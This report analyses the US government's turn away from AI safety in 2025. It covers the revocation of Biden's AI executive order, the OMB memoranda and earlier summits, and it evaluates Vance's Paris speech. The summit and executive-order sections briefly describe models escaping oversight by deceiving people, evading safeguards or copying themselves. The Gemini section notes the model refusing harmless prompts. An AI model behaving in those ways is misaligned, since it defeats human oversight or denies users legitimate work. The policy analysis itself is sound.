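# JD Vance's 2025 Paris speech and the US government's turn away from AI safety

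## What the United States government meant by AI safety before 2025

The United States government began turning away from AI safety, in both language and policy, in January 2025. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on artificial intelligence that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit of governments and companies in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The administration released an AI Action Plan in July 2025, and in June 2026 it set up voluntary government testing of the most capable AI models before their release. The extent and nature of the turn depend on what officials had previously meant by safety.

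US officials had no settled definition of AI safety. The British government acknowledged the same problem in October 2023, as it prepared an international summit on the subject. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined the term broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. In practice, the meaning depended on which harms a given official had in mind, and three groups of harms recur in the documents of the period.

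### Misuse, loss of control and social harm

Catastrophic misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do damage on a large scale, and the system follows the person's instructions. The standard examples are a biological weapon that a terrorist could not have made without AI, and a cyberattack on a power grid or a hospital network.

Loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm, is the risk that an advanced system pursues goals its developers did not choose and that people can no longer correct it or switch it off. In 2023 officials treated this as a future risk. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) records the view, from a session on the topic, that the systems of the time were relatively easy to control because they needed human prompting and generally failed when they had to plan over time.

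Social harms are more ordinary and were already happening. They include hiring or policing software that treats some groups worse than others, false news reports and faked images, and loss of privacy. The categories of risk overlap. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Capabilities Risks Report*, a discussion paper for the same summit, listed disinformation campaigns under misuse but the decay of the "information environment" under societal harms.

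The groups also differ greatly in how controversial they are in American politics. Hardly any politician would argue that people should be free to build a pathogen with a chatbot. Bias and misinformation involve old disputes over civil rights and free speech, and when a government promises to act on them, some voters will think it wants to decide what people may say.

The Biden administration knowingly chose the wide meaning of AI safety. On 1 November 2023, the day the British summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she granted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons might endanger humanity. She then asked whether the threat was not also existential for an elderly man who loses his health cover to a faulty algorithm, or a young father in prison because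 of biased facial recognition. She argued that a definition of AI safety had to include the "full spectrum of AI risk". The Conservative government in the UK, a US ally, was already using a narrower meaning. It had limited the summit's focus to misuse and loss of control and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and each country's own processes, while insisting that it did not mean to play them down.

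A year later, Biden used the wide meaning in an instruction to officials. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he signed in October, made the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department unit that Harris had announced in her London speech, the government's main point of contact for AI developers. It also directed the department to lead voluntary pre-release tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which are misuse risks, and "system autonomy", which is a loss-of-control risk. The memorandum added that testing should also, "as appropriate", address risks to civil rights and liberties, including privacy, discrimination and bias, and freedom of expression.

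A single paragraph thus assigned all three meanings of safety to one department and one programme of tests. A politician who wanted Washington to stop policing bias was attacking the programme that also tested whether AI would help with nerve agents. If he attacked "AI safety" by name, nobody could tell from those words alone how much of it he wanted to end, so even researchers who had never worked on bias had reason to feel threatened.

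The memorandum also shows how easily these meanings of AI safety can be separated. Its main instruction covers weapons and autonomy, while a separate, qualified sentence covers bias. A later president could delete that sentence without changing the weapons tests. Much of the disagreement over 2025 is about whether the Trump administration did something like that or something broader.

### The company pledges of 2023

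The same mixture is already present in the first agreement that the Biden White House reached with AI companies. In July 2023 seven of them made a set of voluntary promises; the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments under three headings:

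- **Safety.** Companies would test their models by attacking them, with their own staff and with outsiders, a practice known as red-teaming. They would share information with governments and with one another about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards.
- **Security.** They would guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, so that whoever copies them has the model) and reward outsiders who reported flaws.
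- **Trust.** They would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, support research on bias and privacy, and build systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The red-teaming promise listed five things to look for: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the effects of connecting a model to tools and physical systems; the capacity of models to copy themselves; and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". People could focus on the entries that mattered to them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned mainly with catastrophic risks, welcomed the pledges in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and gave biology, cyber and self-replication as its examples of red-teaming.

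The pledges were weaker than the list might suggest. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded existing products such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The text provides for no inspector or penalty. The White House presented the pledges as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Harris called them a "minimum baseline" and warned that, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of public safety.

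That regulation had not arrived by January 2025, so by their own terms the pledges still stood. A new president could not revoke them, because no presidential order had created them. But no official had a duty to hold the companies to them, and a White House that lost interest could stop asking the companies to comply.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The Paris meeting at which Vance spoke was the third in a series. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with room for about 100 participants. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a closing statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023).

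In the declaration the governments traced the substantial risks of frontier AI to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control", and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Fairness, privacy and bias come up as well, mostly in a passage on AI in daily life. As for what the governments undertook to do, they would:

- build a shared scientific understanding of the risks;
- develop policies at home in proportion to those risks, with room for national differences;
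- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- meet again in 2024.

The founding text of the safety summits did not have the force of a treaty. The governments also agreed in it that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so it already reflected the worry about overregulation that Vance would make his theme in Paris.

Some of the more practical work took place alongside the declaration. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reports that a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, which did not include China, met the heads of leading AI companies to discuss safety testing. British ministers also told Parliament that they had launched a national AI Safety Institute and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science.

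South Korea and Britain jointly chaired the second meeting, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its title, the AI Seoul Summit, dropped the word "safety". The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three of the summit's texts. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries, again including the United States, and of the European Union declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were interrelated goals. They also supported creating safety institutes and stated their ambition to link such bodies in an international network.

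On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed a longer statement, this time without China. It is the most specific of the summit texts about what would make a model dangerous. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model able or inclined to escape human oversight, whether by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

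The ministers opened their section on safety with a call to guard against the "full spectrum of AI risks", nearly Harris's phrase. But the word "bias" does not appear in any of the three Seoul texts, which address fair treatment mostly under the heading of inclusivity. The French had named the next meeting the AI Action Summit well before Trump won the election of November 2024. The retreat of the word "safety" from international AI policy therefore began before Vance's speech. But the governments had not disowned safety work before 2025, and in Seoul they had made it more precise.

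### What an executive order can and cannot do

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, was the centre of his domestic AI policy. It gave federal agencies tasks ranging from security to civil rights. Because it was an executive order, the next president could revoke it without Congress, and Trump did so in January 2025.

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. A valid order has the force of law. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research Service, that each order must draw on authority the president already has, either from the Constitution or from an act of Congress.

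The leading case is *Youngstown*, from 1952. President Harry Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the power to do so. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied him the power, and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

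For AI policy, this means a president can quite freely tell the Commerce Department to write testing guidance, or tell agencies how to use AI themselves. To demand something of a private company, he generally needs a statute. Richards's example is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritize contracts and direct supplies for national defence. Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running in the pandemic, and Biden relied on it to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. A president also cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

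An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can normally revoke it at once by signing another, without consulting Congress or the courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed him in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Congress can prevent such reversals by writing an order's terms into statute, as it did with a series of sanctions on Russia. Harris had spoken in London of working with Congress to codify protections on AI, but Congress never codified the Biden order.

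Revoking an executive order does not necessarily undo everything that agencies have done under it. Richards notes that when Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on how agencies make rules, he added an instruction to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that carried them out. An order may also achieve less than the president hopes. In his first week, Obama signed one that his administration presented as the first step in closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which is still open.

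The Biden administration's main AI safety measures were the executive order, the memorandum on testing, the company pledges and the summit declarations, and Congress had enacted none of them. A new president could revoke the order on his first day and ignore the pledges and declarations without breaking any law. The standards, staff and testing arrangements that agencies had built up since 2023 would take longer to undo, if he wanted to undo them.

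## The revocation of Biden's AI executive order

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. It gave federal agencies a long list of tasks, with deadlines from 30 days to about a year and a half. Most of them bound only the government. The main exception required companies that trained very large AI models or owned very large computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department.

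### What Biden ordered

Biden used AI safety in the wide sense that Harris would defend in London two days later. In his opening paragraph he named fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security as dangers of irresponsible AI use. The tasks were equally varied:

- **Weapons and cyberattacks.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether a model's answers could help someone create a nuclear, chemical or biological threat. The White House science office was to draw up a screening scheme for companies that sell synthetic DNA.
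- **Growth of the industry.** Biden asked for faster visas for AI experts, a pilot programme to share computing power and data with researchers, and 500 newly trained scientists by 2025.
- **Workers, civil rights and privacy.** The Labor Department was to publish advice for employers, and the Justice Department was to coordinate the enforcement of existing civil rights law where software discriminates.
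- **The government's own use of AI.** Each agency was to appoint a Chief AI Officer and apply minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety.

### The duty to report

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act. He gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control by deception. The order was broad, but its main demand on AI developers rested on the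 narrow meaning of safety, since these examples cover misuse and loss of control but not bias.

Companies had to describe their training plans and their protections against theft, say who held the model's weights, and report the results of red-team tests, along with any measures taken in response. Until NIST had written its guidance, they had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. The section did not let the government license a model or delay its release, even if the test results were alarming.

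Commerce was to decide which models and clusters were large enough to count. In the meantime Biden set the thresholds himself, in operations, the single arithmetical steps that a computer performs:

- For most models, the duty began above 10²⁶ operations in training.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, it began above 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower.
- A computing cluster counted if it stood in a single data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

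As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate training compute by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 38 per cent of the general threshold. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold. A company planning such a model would have had to report before training began, because the duty also covered planned work.

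A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, but the owner of such a cluster could still have trained a reportable model within weeks.

Commerce gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which already had authority under the Defense Production Act to survey industries, as Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) explains. The bureau first sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). In September 2024, the bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed making the reports routine.

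Under the proposal, companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of their plans for the following six months. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the bureau kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models but would have counted only clusters with connections of 300 gigabits per second or more, three times the speed in Biden's order. After each notice, the bureau would have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development*. The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

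### The promise to repeal and the order of 20 January

By then the Republican Party had been promising for six months to repeal the order. In its July 2024 platform, the party called the order dangerous, saying it hindered innovation and imposed radical left-wing ideas on the development of AI. The party promised instead to support AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing.

The second complaint was clearly aimed at the order's language on equity. Biden had written that AI policy must be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights", and he had cited his earlier order on racial equity as a foundation. The platform did not object to tests for biological weapons, but it promised to repeal the whole order.

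Trump kept the promise within hours of taking office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Executive Order 14148, revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order (section 2(ggg)). In the opening section, Trump justified the revocations by attacking diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but gave no reason that concerned AI.

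Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order, though many accounts credit Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. The mistake is understandable, because the later order dealt only with AI and, according to its first section, "revokes certain existing AI policies". But further down, Trump referred to Biden's order as already revoked. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, he reported that Executive Order 14148 had revoked it. The notes to the US Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, also list the Biden order as revoked by Executive Order 14148.

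On 20 January Trump cancelled Biden's instructions, including the one to collect reports from AI developers, but what agencies had already done under them remained in place. Section 3 of Trump's order told his domestic and economic policy directors to review everything done under all the orders it revoked and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The order of 23 January turned this general instruction into a specific one for AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) is therefore not quite right to describe the first order as leaving those earlier agency actions unaddressed.

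### The order of 23 January

The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", takes up less than two pages. Its core policy, stated in one sentence, is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Neither "safety" nor "risk" appears in the text, and "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's revoked order.

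Trump also wrote that American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but he did not define the phrase. Biden had used "bias" to mean the unequal treatment of different groups, whereas Trump used it to mean political slant. A developer who adjusted a model to treat groups more equally might now be introducing bias in Trump's sense.

The first of the order's three instructions gave Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan for achieving dominance in AI. The plan came out in July 2025.

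Second, the same three advisers were to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order, and identify any that was or might be inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", and grant all available exemptions until they had finished. The standard was broad, but it did not require agencies to cancel everything. National security was one of the new policy's purposes, so an official could argue that testing models for help with biological weapons served American dominance, but a programme on algorithmic discrimination was much harder to defend.

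Finally, Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, 60 days to revise "as necessary" two Biden memoranda on how the government itself uses and buys AI. The revisions were milder than his language about Biden's policies suggested.

### What the budget office kept

OMB issued the two replacements on 3 April 2025, ten days late. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), or M-25-21, rescinded *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Management and Budget, 2024), or M-24-10. In a White House release (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated procurement for the government's slow adoption of AI.

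Yet most of the administrative requirements survived. Agencies still had to have a Chief AI Officer. At least 57 had filled the post by July 2024, according to Brookings. The larger agencies kept their AI governance boards, and nearly all agencies still had to publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI.

Biden's OMB had set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Trump's OMB kept these safeguards but merged the two categories into "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health, or critical infrastructure. An agency that wants software to decide who receives a benefit, for example, must follow M-25-21. It must test the software before use, write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not help develop the software review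 the assessment, monitor the results, and train the staff who operate it. It must also keep humans in charge, take public feedback and, where appropriate, give people denied the benefit a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If the software cannot meet these standards, the agency must stop using it.

A Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and small pilot programmes were exempt on certain conditions. Biden's version also allowed waivers, but Brookings points out that agencies now had to disclose them publicly. The Federation of American Scientists calls the new model more flexible and more dependent on each agency's choices. Biden's deadline for compliance had been 1 December 2024, and the new one was in April 2026.

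OMB kept rules against bias as discrimination but removed those promoting "equity" as a political programme. M-24-10 had required Chief AI Officers to promote "equity and inclusion" in their agencies' AI governance, and each governance board to include an official responsible for equity. OMB dropped both requirements. The boards still had to include officials for civil rights and civil liberties, and impact assessments still had to address unlawful discrimination. Biden had also wanted agencies to notify people when they used AI on them, but the seven minimum practices of 2025 include no general duty to do so. OMB also removed election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent from its list of uses presumed to be sensitive.

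The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing and applies to tenders issued after 1 October 2025. It tells agencies to buy American AI where they can. It also bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Brookings did not find this protection in the Biden version.

Brookings concludes that the continuity between the memoranda is more striking than the change. That is a fair reading, but the memoranda govern only how federal agencies use and buy AI. They exclude national security systems and do not require companies to test frontier models. Part of the continuity also has a legal explanation, because both versions of the main memorandum rest on the AI in Government Act of 2020. The new version also draws on an order about trustworthy AI that Trump signed in his first term. Revoking Biden's order did not affect the act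 or the earlier Trump order.

### What ended and what survived

What happened to each part of Biden's order depended largely on whether an agency had finished its task by January 2025 and whether the work had another legal basis.

| Measure | State in January 2025 | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs, clusters and red-team results | Commerce had surveyed companies and proposed a quarterly rule | Ended: Trump revoked the instruction before Commerce issued a final rule |
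| Reports on foreigners who train large models on US cloud services | Biden had told Commerce to propose rules | Instruction ended; the national emergency over cyberattacks that supported it stayed in force |
| NIST guidance on generative AI and red-teaming | NIST had published guidance on generative AI in 2024; guidance on misuse of dual-use models was still a draft | Partly completed, then subject to Trump's review |
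| Report on models with publicly available weights | Commerce had published it in July 2024 | Already completed |
| National security memorandum on AI | Biden had signed it in October 2024 | Already completed; under review from 20 January, but neither January order revoked it |
| Chief AI Officers, governance boards and inventories | In operation | Kept in M-25-21 |
| Safeguards for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | In force, with a deadline that had just passed | Kept under another name, as rules for high-impact AI |
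| Guidance on buying AI | In force | Replaced by M-25-22 |
| Equity as an aim of federal AI policy | Written into the order and M-24-10 | Ended; civil rights statutes still applied |
| Executive Order 14141 on data centres (a separate Biden order) | Six days old | Survived until 23 July 2025, when Trump replaced it |

The national security memorandum mattered most for AI safety, because Biden had used it to tell the AI Safety Institute to lead voluntary tests of frontier models. Trump did not include it among the 78 actions he revoked on 20 January. He told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. The memorandum also fell under the review that Trump ordered on 23 January, because Biden's AI order had called for it. The institute continued to operate, and the administration renamed it in June 2025.

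The White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), which Biden signed on 14 January, aimed to speed up the construction of data centres for AI. Trump left it off the list of orders he revoked on 20 January. The list included an order that Biden had signed two days after this one, so the omission was probably deliberate. Trump revoked it on 23 July in Executive Order 14318, which offered federal land, financial support and faster environmental reviews for large data centres. He changed the terms but shared Biden's aim of building more data centres.

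### The claim that the order paralysed the industry

In an executive order of December 2025, Trump described Biden's policy as an attempt to "paralyze" the AI industry. That charge is hard to support given what companies had to do in January 2025. Those that Commerce had identified had to answer a survey. Quarterly reporting was still a proposal, and even the final version would have asked for information without giving Commerce a veto over any model. Companies kept training and releasing larger models, including Llama 3.1, during the 15 months the order was in force. Biden had also tried to help the industry by easing visas and advising agencies against general bans on generative AI.

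Critics had a better argument about what the order might lead to. Biden had told officials to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, and had asked for recommendations on regulating how companies train, release and use models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. He had also called for "rigorous regulation" against discrimination. An investor could reasonably have expected heavier regulation to follow the reporting requirements. Some companies may have changed their plans because they feared those future rules, even though the industry kept growing, but that would fall far short of paralysis.

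The revocation therefore saved companies little work. It had a larger effect on the government, which gave up its only general requirement that developers of the largest models share their safety test results. Trump issued a new order on frontier models in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but that its oversight of the models is voluntary.

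## Vance's speech in Paris

Trump's January orders gave few reasons for the change in AI policy. Vance gave some on 11 February 2025 in a speech at the Grand Palais in Paris, during the AI Action Summit, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted with Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India. It was his first major policy speech as vice president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). Macron wanted the summit to be optimistic and to emphasise innovation and investment, as the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) notes.

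Several versions of the speech circulate, and some are unreliable. Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) is a timed transcript of 2,364 words that covers fifteen and a half minutes and keeps Vance's false starts. A chatbot corrected the grammar in an online copy, lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025). Fortune's headline for Adamson and Madhani's *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* (2025) wrongly credits Vance with a promise to cut red tape, which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made.

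Another news report, Value The Markets' *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation*, says that Vance criticised Biden's administration as too risk-averse and mocked Harris's 2023 speech, but he names neither of them in the transcript. He said that people at "conferences like this" tend to be too risk-averse, and that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". The last remark referred to the Bletchley Park summit, though listeners who remembered Harris's speech may have heard an allusion to her.

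### The four announced points

Vance announced four main points near the start:

1. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States would be the preferred partner of other countries and of businesses.
2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, so the administration would encourage growth. He hoped to hear a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's other conversations.
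3. AI must stay free from ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into a tool of authoritarian censorship.
4. AI would follow a "pro-worker growth path" and create jobs in the United States.

The law firm Mintz expected these points to shape the AI Action Plan, which officials were then preparing (*Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities*, 2025).

To support his claim of American leadership, Vance said that the country had every part of the "AI stack", including advanced chip design, the best algorithms and the applications built on them. He promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States, with chips designed and made there. John Mullins, in London Business School's *Deconstructing JD Vance's speech on AI* (2025), thought this too confident, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just produced a model comparable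 to OpenAI's at relatively low cost. The news had wiped billions off the value of companies such as the chip designer Nvidia. Such competition weakens Vance's claim to a secure lead, but it also gives him a reason to move quickly.

### Early restriction as paralysis

Vance's general case against regulation is that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, comparable to the steam engine or Bessemer steel, but overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks needed to bring it about. He argues that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations".

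Vance cited the American record as evidence, attributing the country's lead in AI to an open regulatory environment that had encouraged companies to experiment and invest. He said the world was expected to spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028, and that more than half would probably go to the United States. He gave no source for the estimate, and a spending forecast cannot show what causes the spending. The United States also has large capital markets and the biggest cloud companies, which would attract investment under many different rules.

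American companies have invested heavily in recent years under light regulation, which gives Vance's argument some support. But they kept investing while Biden's reporting duty was in force, so light regulation evidently could include a safety measure of that kind.

Rules differ in how they affect developers, but Vance spoke of regulation in terms of how much a country has. A company can release its product on schedule if it only has to report its test results, but not if it must wait for a licence. Some of Vance's fellow Republicans had already proposed rules that fell short of licensing. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, John Thune promoted a bipartisan bill he had introduced, which would put basic safety guardrails on the riskiest uses of AI without requiring a burdensome audit or government approval, according to the transcript by Tech Policy Press. Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic co-sponsor,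 said the bill would have the Commerce Department set minimum testing standards for systems such as those that manage the electric grid.

Vance's argument does not rule out a bill like Thune's. He objected to "excessive" regulation and to an "overly precautionary" regime, and both phrases imply that some regulation and precaution are acceptable. He never said how much, so a listener could not tell whether he would have supported Thune's bill.

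Vance also discussed the drawbacks of regulation but not the risks of going without it. Von der Leyen told the same summit that AI had to be safe and needed people's confidence. If she was right, a serious accident could slow the spread of AI more than a testing requirement would.

### Safety rules that serve incumbents

Vance then questioned the motives of people who ask for regulation, saying that those who demanded it most aggressively very often already had an advantage in the market. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asked for safety regulations, political leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He was warning about what is usually called regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to their own advantage.

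He had made the same argument seven months earlier, as a senator from Ohio, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on privacy and AI on 11 July 2024. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-732*, Vance began by admitting that he had a number of worries about AI. For example, more believable chatbots might make it easier for predators to prey on children online. But he feared that people would use this "legitimate concern" to justify premature regulation, which would entrench the existing technology companies and keep out new ones. He said that chief executives of large companies often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers and urge it to regulate as quickly as possible. Axios (2024) reported the argument that day and called Vance a leading contender to be Trump's running mate.

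The argument is economically sound, because much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same whatever the size of the company. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $100 billion spends 0.005 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. Morgan Reed of the App Association, a trade group for small software companies, told Vance that he completely agreed. He was most worried about proposals for a federal agency to license large language models. He said the companies with the time and the lawyers to get through the licensing process would win, whether or not they had the best technology, and perhaps three to five competitors would remain. Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, went further and accused the Biden administration and big technology companies of an "unholy alliance" against future competitors.

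Vance named no company in Paris, but he could have cited OpenAI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable models. By February 2025 Altman, who also attended the Paris summit, had changed his emphasis. When Sky News asked him about regulation, he said that Europeans "don't have to regulate more".

Other evidence about what large companies want is just as awkward for Vance. A few minutes before Vance spoke at the Senate hearing, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, told the committee that some of them were lobbying against scrutiny of how they trained their models and wanted regulators to look only at what the models produced. Michael Richards (2025), policy director at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, welcomed the Paris speech as a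 much-needed change. Large companies sometimes ask for regulation and sometimes resist it, and in early 2025 at least some of them stood to gain from the policy Vance was announcing.

A danger can be real even if the company warning of it has suspect motives. A rule against helping terrorists build weapons, for example, could both protect the public and benefit an established company. Warnings also came from outside the companies, including from Yoshua Bengio, an academic who led the international scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley.

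Governments can also write rules that spare small companies. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told the senators that companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon could comply with far more rigorous and detailed rules than small businesses, and he recommended a tiered system. Biden's reporting duty worked roughly like this, applying only to enormous training runs and computing clusters. It could still have burdened a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders, but it would not have hindered the "grad students" whom Vance promised in Paris not to snuff out.

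### Image generators and social agendas

After warning about incumbents, Vance complained that governments, businesses and nonprofit organisations had advanced unpopular and "ahistorical social agendas through AI". He cited image generators that depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He said people laughed at this but should remember the lesson. He said the administration would ensure that AI systems developed in America were free from ideological bias and never restricted citizens' right to free speech.

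He did not say whose image generators he meant, but the description fits Google's Gemini chatbot. A photograph published by News4JAX (2025) shows Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listening in the Grand Palais.

Google added image generation to Gemini in early February 2024. Users soon found that it gave historical figures the wrong race. In an example from The Verge, a request for a German soldier from 1943 produced pictures of what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. On 22 February, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk had called Google "woke" and that the company had suspended the feature.

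In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, Google executive Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had adjusted the feature to show a range of people for general requests, such as one for football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely. Image generators often exaggerate stereotypes, and The Verge thought it plausible that Google was trying to correct this older fault. The Washington Post, for example, had found that a request for "a productive person" produced only white people.

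The episode supports part of Vance's complaint. A large company built a social aim into a product, which then gave users historically false images. But Raghavan described a mistake in tuning and mentioned no law or official request behind it. Public ridicule made Google withdraw the feature about three weeks after launch, without government intervention. If the market can correct such mistakes that quickly, it is not obvious why the administration needed to ensure that AI was free from bias.

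The promise also conflicts with Vance's defence of free speech. To enforce it, officials would have to decide which answers and pictures count as ideological and limit what companies' products may generate. Vance said Americans could be trusted to consume information and debate it in the open, and on that principle the government might have let users judge a slanted chatbot for themselves.

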